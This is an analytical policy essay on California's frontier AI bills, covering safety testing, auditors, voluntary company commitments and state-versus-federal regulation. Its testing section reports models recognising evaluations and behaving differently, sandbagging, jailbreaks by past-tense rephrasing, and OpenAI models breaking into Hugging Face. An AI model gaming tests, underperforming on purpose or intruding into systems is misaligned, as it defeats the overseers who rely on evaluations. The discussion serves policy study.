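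| Test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Weak: catches 60%, wrongly flags 20% | 6 | 4 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Better: catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 9 | 1 | 19 | 0.6% |

Even the weak test is worth running, because it roughly halves the chance that a cleared model is dangerous. But developers who withheld every flagged model would withhold 38 harmless ones to stop six dangerous ones. Developers who only wanted passing results could choose a test that never flags anything, and they would then release all ten dangerous models.

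The bill offered some protection against empty paperwork, since courts would have had to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks. It also let a developer respond to a worrying result with stronger safeguards instead of withholding the model. But neither provision would have let a company know beforehand how much testing was enough, and the state's first guidance was not due until 2027.

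Lofgren was therefore right that the tests could not support a pass-or-fail rule for models. The bill contained no such rule. It required developers to run tests and keep the results, a duty that depended much less on the quality of the science than a pass mark would have.

### The duty in 2024 and in 2026

The testing duty had four parts, and they have not developed at the same pace.

| Part of the duty | In 2024 | In 2026 |
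|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the model can enable critical harm | Expert questions, attempts to extract dangerous help, small trials with people | Much harder tasks, but the best models pass too many of them |
| Account for later modification | Remove the refusals and test again | The same, with better tests of models that use tools; future tools remain unknown |
| Record the tests so that others can repeat them | Easy for automated tests, hard for trials with people | The same, though a few outsiders get short periods of access |
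| Have an auditor check | No agreed standards and very few auditors | A few specialist evaluators; state criteria for assessors due by 2028 |

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, worked on questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance. A developer could therefore run a serious test before the legislature voted, but the test did not settle how much a model would help a real attacker.

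Testing was in one way easier when SB 1047 was debated, because models failed tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model can't answer the questions a weapon-maker would ask, its developer can be fairly confident that it offers little help. Correct answers are harder to interpret. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

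The same thing happened in tests of models' ability to do AI research, which bear on the bill's clause about using one model to create another. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

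Lofgren's advice to wait assumed that the science of safety testing would mature, which it has not yet done. Testers have better tools than in 2024, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder since the start of 2025.

### From a test score to real harm

A model's score on a dangerous subject does not establish whether it can cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by taking shortcuts, and that models can behave differently with real users. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on matters such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

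Testers also cannot think of everything users will try. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Experts can also overestimate the risk. In the 2025 biology trial, AI helped beginners in the laboratory far less than experts had forecast.

The limits of safety testing matter most for SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". A developer can test whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but to estimate the risk of an attack, it must also estimate things that no test of a model measures, such as how many people would attempt one. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where products often have to meet numerical standards of reliability. Computer scientists can't yet give that kind of assurance about a model's behaviour.

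### Tests with and without safeguards

SB 1047 required developers to judge both what a model could do and how risky an ordinary release would be, and these judgements need different tests. A developer should test the model's capabilities with its safeguards removed, since a thief or a determined user may remove them, and assess the risk of an ordinary release with the safeguards customers will have in place. The bill provided for both by requiring the testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" and to cover later modifications.

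Recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain both kinds of test. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested whether a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign. It also tested the ordinary model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. That result describes the model without those safeguards, but a reader could easily take it to describe the product that customers use.

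Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One test of underlying ability can serve for both, but releasing Fable to everyone carries a different risk from releasing Mythos to approved organisations. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. This is useful evidence about the attacks its testers tried, but weaker evidence about attacks not yet invented.

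In 2024, a developer could do more about modification than about any other part of the duty. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals was already cheap, so a developer had no good excuse for testing only the version that refused harmful requests. Testing a modification that used up to 3×10^25 operations would have meant paying for something close to a second frontier training run, and a developer could not test the model with software that did not exist yet. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court could expect a developer to run the cheap test and excuse it for not running the others.

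### Models that recognise tests

A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

Anthropic reported a marked increase in evaluation awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to review transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

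The figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved deceptively 43 percent of the time, because the choice might be harmless. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

How much the problem matters depends on that missing estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it recognises a test and in 5 percent when it does not. If it recognises 32 percent of the tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 3.7 percent. If it recognises 43 percent, the measured rate falls to 3.3 percent, even though the model still misbehaves 5 percent of the time in real use. But if recognising a test makes no difference to its behaviour, the measured rate is accurate however many tests it recognises.

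This weakens the evidence most for the category of critical harm in SB 1047 in which a model acts with little human oversight, because the developer needs to know what the model will choose to do. Tests of whether a model can help a person make a weapon depend less on its choices, but they can also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed when researchers evaluated them, a pattern called sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

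A developer can compare how a model behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, and publish the difference. Few people would have called a company careless for omitting this in 2024, but a court could reasonably expect it in 2026, at least from a company that already has the tools to look for signs that a model recognises a test.

### Records that others could use

Others can repeat an automated test only if the developer keeps the questions, scoring rules, settings and exact version of the model. Any competent developer could have done that in 2024. A trial with people is harder to repeat because another group of volunteers may have different skills.

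Outsiders would have needed more than detailed records to check the results. The bill did not require developers to publish the records or let independent researchers use unreleased models. The auditor could have seen whatever unredacted materials the audit required, and the Attorney General could have sought the rest in a lawsuit.

METR's work for Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 is an example of outside checking. METR (2026) had ten business days of access, including to the model's visible reasoning. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. METR was unpaid. It wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic had the chance to edit it before METR approved it.

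METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 concern an early snapshot of the model and date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. For a broader view, METR (2026) refers readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. An outside opinion is worth more than a company's own, but how much more depends on the evaluator's access, which companies still mostly grant voluntarily.

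### Finding an auditor

The yearly audit was the part of the duty least ready to be put into practice in 2024. An ordinary auditing firm could easily check whether a company had run the tests in its protocol, kept the records and put senior staff in charge. But compliance also required reasonable care, and an auditor can't assess that without judging whether the tests were any good.

Few people could audit AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The groups were opposing another auditing bill, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the committee largely accepted their point. It found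 that several California bills had proposed independent AI audits and that none had become law with the requirement intact.

Supporters of SB 1047 can answer that auditors will stay scarce as long as nobody has to hire them. The shortage has continued during California's two years without a mandate, which is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it. Illinois may provide a better test, because its legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have yearly compliance audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

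Anthropic's position has changed. In March 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026, Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the power to block releases. His comparison to aircraft certification supports outside testing but implies more precision than AI tests can yet provide.

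Outside investigators can also depend heavily on the company they are examining. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also did the work with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that its findings were biased.

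SB 1047 left most of the rules on auditors' independence to the Government Operations Agency. It set penalties for auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly, but the clause was badly drafted. Its $50,000 limit for a first violation applied only to breaches of the separate rules for computing clusters, so an auditor could not have been sure of the penalty for a first offence.

### California's framework for assessors

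Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of "independent verification organization", an auditor that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 assigns the work it requires to the same agency that would have regulated audits under SB 1047. The table compares the two measures, using the text of the new law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

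| | SB 1047 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to hire an outsider? | Yes, every year from 2026 | No |
| What does the outsider assess? | Whether the developer complied with the bill | The risks of a system or model |
| When are the state's rules due? | Binding audit rules by 1 January 2027 | Criteria for assessors by 1 January 2028 |
| How does it protect independence? | Mostly through later rules | Payment cannot depend on the result; the developer cannot control the assessor |
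| What is the effect in court? | No special rule for audits | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers who is qualified to assess a model but doesn't specify what tests a model must pass. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The version before the Assembly committee in July would have required a commission to write two levels of safety standards, but the final law dropped them.

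An earlier draft would have given an assessment much more weight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have been a serious mistake with tests as unreliable as today's. In the invented example, 156 models pass the weak test, and four of them are dangerous. People hurt by those four would have had to overcome a presumption based on the test that missed the danger. Under the final law, a developer can still cite the assessment, and the victim can argue that it was a poor one.

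SB 813 meets part of Lofgren's objection by establishing who is competent to judge before the state requires anyone to hire them, but this takes longer. Each recognised organisation must report on its methods every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates it. If the agency takes until its deadline, the first reports will arrive in 2029, three years after SB 1047 would have required its first audits.

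## Whether the bill only made voluntary promises binding

In 2024 almost all safety work on frontier models was voluntary, just as hiring an assessor is under California's 2026 law on assessors. The largest companies had publicly promised to do much of this work, and Wiener said his bill only asked them to carry out the testing they had repeatedly promised.

### What companies had promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments, four of which overlap with SB 1047: testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks, and publishing reports on models' abilities,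 limits and safety tests. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they had accepted that a law might replace the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below them.

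Three leading developers already had safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks relied on if-then commitments, under which a company would add certain safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe.

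### What the bill copied, added and left out

| Subject | Promises by mid-2024 | Final bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests by staff and outsiders | Assess the risk of critical harm and keep repeatable records | Testing copied, records added |
| Security of weights | Protect unreleased weights, including from insiders | Protect the model from theft before training starts | Copied |
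| Conditions for stopping | Pause or hold back a model if safeguards fall short | Be able to shut down, say when, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Legal ban on release added, pause in training left out |
| Publication | Frameworks and reports on new models | Publish the safety and security protocol and audit reports | Protocol copied, audit reports added, reports on each model left out |
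| Outside review | Outside testers and rewards for finding flaws | Yearly audit of compliance | Audit added, outside testers left out |
| Incidents | Share information about risks | Tell the Attorney General within 72 hours | Deadline added |

The bill also left out the White House commitments on watermarking and research into social harms. It would have protected employees who gave warnings and applied to any developer above its thresholds, including those that had made no voluntary commitments.

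The claim that SB 1047 only made voluntary promises binding is about half right. Its requirements for testing, security and a published plan came from what leading companies said they did, but the yearly audit, the incident deadline and the Attorney General's power to sue did not. The bill was weaker than Anthropic's promises in one respect, because it did not expressly require a developer to stop training a dangerous model. A developer that wrote such a pause into its protocol would have had to follow it, but could also have changed the protocol.

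### The argument for holding companies to their word

Google and Meta had both signed the White House commitments, and both fought the bill. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (The Markup, 2024). Supporters could fairly ask why a company would object so strongly to tests it had already agreed to run. The companies' earlier agreement is a good answer to anyone who called the tests impossible, but a company can be willing to run a test and still not want a court to judge how well it did so.

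Supporters' better argument was that the competition that discourages long testing also makes companies more likely to break voluntary promises. A company has the least to lose by breaking such a promise when the pressure to break it is greatest, whereas a law would bind the main competitors at the same time.

On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) puts the number at around 120, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At least 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill. The signers included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was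 feasible for companies to test for these risks and add reasonable safeguards.

The letter is some evidence that the duties were workable, because some of the signers did the kind of work involved, and those whose employers opposed the bill had little to gain by signing. It doesn't show what most employees thought, since these companies had many thousands of them and the signers chose to take part.

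### The argument for leaving promises voluntary

Critics can reply that a company will word its commitments differently if a court may read them, and will set easier targets or none if it can be penalised for missing them. A law may also lock in early methods before anyone knows which ones work. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the White House commitments, concede that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk.

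Even without a law, Anthropic's policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Legal penalties would have strengthened this perverse incentive. SB 1047 partly avoided the problem because its ban depended on the actual risk, regardless of what the company declared.

### Whether companies kept their promises

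Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. The companies averaged 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. On security of model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54 percent.

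A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so these figures don't show the share of promises broken. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some signers barely develop models of their own. The scores do show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises, which is the problem that SB 1047's records and audits were meant to solve.

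Vague wording makes checking even harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores on such criteria are unsurprising in a young industry, but a company that combined the best practices already in its competitors' frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing new practices. Many frameworks said only that a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which is a hard promise to break.

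Two disputes over OpenAI concern how to interpret its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI rejected that reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Calvin told Fortune that the model involved seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development continues. The Midas Project's founder agreed. Both claims are critics' interpretations, and neither establishes a violation.

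### When Anthropic dropped its pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is very close to what supporters of SB 1047 had warned about. Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

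Williams and Freund give reasons not to overstate the change. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that it would ever pause. In October 2024 Anthropic had widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new version also promised a public risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only internally. But Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and the safety goals in its new roadmap are not binding.

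Although nobody could enforce the voluntary policy, it had also led Anthropic to spend money on safety, at least while the company could afford the cost. Anthropic says it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply, and put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025.

The fines under SB 1047 and SB 53 could be far smaller than the sales a company would lose by keeping a safety promise. Suppose Company D spent $150 million on training compute and has promised to delay a model until a safeguard is ready, and the three-month delay would cost it $300 million in sales. If the promise is voluntary, breaking it harms only the company's reputation. Under SB 53, the company could also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework. Under SB 1047, it could have been fined at most $15 million for a first violation, which is 10% of what it spent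 on compute.

A court order blocking the release would matter much more. SB 1047 allowed one, but the Attorney General would have had to find out in time and persuade a court to issue it. D could not have escaped the ban on unreasonable risk by rewriting its protocol or pointing to a reckless competitor. Under SB 53, D could publish a weaker framework with a justification and then follow that.

### What changed after publication became compulsory

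SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, which allows a partial test of the critics' predictions. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Some of the clearest examples are:

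| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold based on AI progress speeding up, for example, twofold | The same threshold without the figure |
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough |
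| xAI | A numerical limit on a model's dishonesty in a test | A general standard of acceptable risk |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every 12 months |

The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, about 48 percent of all changes weakened a commitment. The count also gives deleting a commitment to pause the same weight as a small change in wording. Language models did much of the classification, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Even so, the examples show that companies loosened important promises.

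The share of weakenings in companies' revisions to their promises fell from 78 percent before SB 53 took effect in 2026 to 72 percent afterwards. If binding rules made companies promise less, that share should have risen. Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to show cause and effect, but they give no sign that companies weakened their promises faster.

Microsoft's schedule change is the best evidence for the critics. The company wrote in its list of changes that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". A legal minimum appears to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice. SB 1047 also required a yearly review, so it could have had the same effect.

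Companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its older Preparedness Framework can go further. The critics were partly right, because a company may promise less in the document that a state can enforce and keep its more ambitious goals in a voluntary one.

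Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months after it took effect, the company dropped the pause from its voluntary document. It announced that change openly, but Zhu found that its account of the revision did not mention 27 of 86 significant changes, even in general terms. One of those 27 changes moved promises about security audits into the compliance framework and made them less detailed. Zhu counts this as a weakening, although the state can enforce the new version.

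A developer that wrote only a minimal document to satisfy the law would have taken a greater risk under SB 1047 than under SB 53. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for frameworks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Under SB 1047, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of other developers. The state's lawyers could also have used a company's more ambitious voluntary policy as evidence of what the company itself considered careful.

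So far, the evidence is against the prediction that a law would lock companies into their early safety practices. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its safety policy by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. But SB 53 gives companies unusual freedom to revise their policies, and SB 1047's fixed requirements, such as the yearly audit, would have been harder to change.

SB 53's disclosure rules have problems too. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it need not list what changed. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions did not fully identify 60 percent of significant changes before 2026 and 67 percent afterwards. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, which weakened 24 commitments. The law does not define a material modification, so it is unclear when a company must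 justify a change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. The Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. SB 1047's audits would have given the state another source of information, if developers could have found competent auditors.

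*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, is more favourable. It calls the law a critical first step because it lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. But the report also says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and it recommends that the state strengthen outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined AI companies or the state agency that receives incident reports, so they are close to the law's operation but not wholly detached from it.

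## Whether a state should regulate frontier AI

SB 53 and the proposals to strengthen it rest on the assumption that California should have its own rules for frontier models. In 2024, some of SB 1047's most influential opponents said such rules should be left to the federal government, whatever they contained.

The case against state regulation combines three claims that need different evidence: that California had no right to regulate frontier models, that it lacked the means, and that Congress would do it better. Someone can believe that California had the right and the means and still prefer a federal law.

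### The case for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI (2024) made the fullest argument for federal rather than state regulation in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It wrote that risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were "best managed by the federal government", which has the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. It argued that states competing for the few people with the right expertise would spread that expertise too thinly, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It also said that decisions about open models were tied to export controls, which are a federal matter. OpenAI would have left the states to deal with deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centres and power plants.

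Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on 15 August urging a veto. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as an "admittedly unusual move". Roll Call (2024) reported that Lofgren told Newsom the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

Four days later, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly. They said they had often defended California's laws against federal override, including its privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act. But they thought states should defer when the federal interest is substantial, as they believed it was here. They argued that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries, and that a model released openly in another state would still reach Californians over the internet. To keep people from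 making weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

Such controls would help against pathogens but not against cyberattacks, which need no special equipment. Lofgren and Eshoo also supported several parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections, public computing cluster and public reporting. SB 53 later included versions of all three. They therefore objected at least as much to what California wanted to require as to California acting at all.

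OpenAI also cited Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" on 16 August. But her statement fit OpenAI's argument poorly, because she wanted California to pass AI legislation that would be a model for the nation and thought SB 1047 was the wrong bill.

### The case for acting first

Wiener accepted much of the argument for federal regulation. "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this," he said in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), but he doubted that it would. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". California had stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality, the rule that internet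 providers must treat all traffic alike.

Wiener's floppy-disk line is an exaggeration. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they had helped to write and which led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. But that law organised and funded research and placed no safety duties on developers, so Wiener was right that Congress had not set binding AI safety rules.

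Supporters also argued that the state was taking nothing away from Congress. In *Setting the Record Straight*, one bill sponsor's reply to the House members, Gandhi pointed out that Congress could override the bill at any time. Like any state law, SB 1047 would have given way to a conflicting federal statute.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on this question. In his veto message, he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. People who cite the veto as support for leaving frontier AI to the federal government have therefore misread it.

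### Whether California was allowed to

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can do this with an explicit clause. A state law is also preempted if it conflicts with a federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state rules.

In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress had left the radiation safety of nuclear plants to federal regulators alone, though California could still refuse new plants for economic reasons. The following year it held that federal safety rules did not stop a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium. So even a thorough federal law may leave state negligence law in place.

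In 2024, no federal statute blocked SB 1047. OpenAI's national security argument was about which level of government should regulate AI, and had no bearing on California's legal authority to do so. OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said were regulated mainly at the federal level. The comparison is only partly right, because in 1934 Congress left telephone service within a state to state regulators.

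California's net neutrality law, which Wiener wrote, is a closer precedent. Federal regulators had repealed their own net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from replacing them. California passed its law in 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day Governor Jerry Brown signed it. The department later dropped its suit. The industry also sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block the law. The court reasoned that an agency that had given up its power to regulate could not stop states from regulating.

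The other legal limit comes from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. This is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Writing for a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills risk crossing this line because their costs in other states far outweigh their local benefits. They add that inaction by Congress does not give states authority to pass sweeping AI laws. That is true, but states already have authority over public safety without a grant from Congress.

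The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge 5–4, and all nine justices agreed that large effects outside a state do not automatically make its law invalid. But six of them thought courts could still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in some cases.

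After *Ross*, a state law like SB 1047 faces two main tests. It must not discriminate against businesses from other states, and its burden on interstate commerce must not be clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. SB 1047 would have passed the first test easily, since it treated all developers alike and many of the largest are Californian. The result of the second is harder to predict. In the invented compliance figures used earlier, the duties cost at most 1 percent of a $1 billion training run, which is hard to call excessive for a law meant to prevent mass casualties. But a judge who thought such a disaster unlikely might give less weight to the benefit of preventing it.

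The bill's weakest point was its reach beyond California. The pork law applied only to sales in California, whereas SB 1047 had no such limit, as a16z had complained. In *Ross* the court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. That distinction would have given a developer without Californian customers a strong defence. But all the leading American developers have such customers, so the defence would probably have narrowed the law's application slightly without invalidating it.

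### Whether California had the means

OpenAI's point about expertise is strongest for weapons. An expert may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, and a state agency has no right to see that information. California also has no intelligence service to warn it that a foreign government is trying to steal a model.

But SB 1047 would have required less of the state than this objection implies, because developers would have done the testing and private auditors the checking. The federal guidance that developers would have had to consider could also have drawn on secret information. California would have needed lawyers who could bring a case and enough technical staff to write audit rules and understand incident reports. It would have competed with federal agencies for some of those people, as OpenAI feared, but for far fewer than a state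 testing laboratory would need.

Wiener answered the security objection by citing endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support is good evidence that the bill did not obviously interfere with national defence, but it is not evidence that California's agencies could have judged a difficult case.

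A state such as California cannot sign a treaty, and it can do little about a model that a foreign company publishes. In 2026, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws called on the leading companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They were among the most active state legislators in the field, and they were asking for a voluntary pact because their own laws did not do this. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, outsiders would verify that the companies kept to the agreement.

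### Whether a patchwork appeared

OpenAI's warning about a patchwork of state laws became federal policy under President Trump. The Justice Department's January memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes him as saying that state regulation creates "50 different regulatory regimes". Adam Thierer of R Street told Congress in 2025 that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including more than 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

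These totals have little bearing on SB 1047, because most bills never pass and most AI bills don't concern frontier models. In its memo, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, looked only at laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025, on every AI subject, and found a growing consensus instead of a patchwork.

AEI's October 2026 report counts only three states with frontier safety laws. The laws are also alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies write, follow and publish. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, and Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills.

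The three states' laws differ mainly in their details. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, which California does not. The laws don't contradict each other, so a developer can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each rule, though doing so is inconvenient.

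The similarity of state laws matters more than their number. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that complying with one state's law costs a developer $2 million a year.

| How much each extra law adds | Cost with 3 states | Cost with 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, because the same plan and tests serve everywhere | $2.2 million | $6.9 million |
| $1 million, because half the work is new | $4 million | $51 million |
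| $2 million, because nothing carries over | $6 million | $100 million |

Complying with fifty nearly identical laws would cost only slightly more than complying with three completely different ones. Current laws are closest to the first row of the table, so OpenAI's prediction has not come true for frontier models so far.

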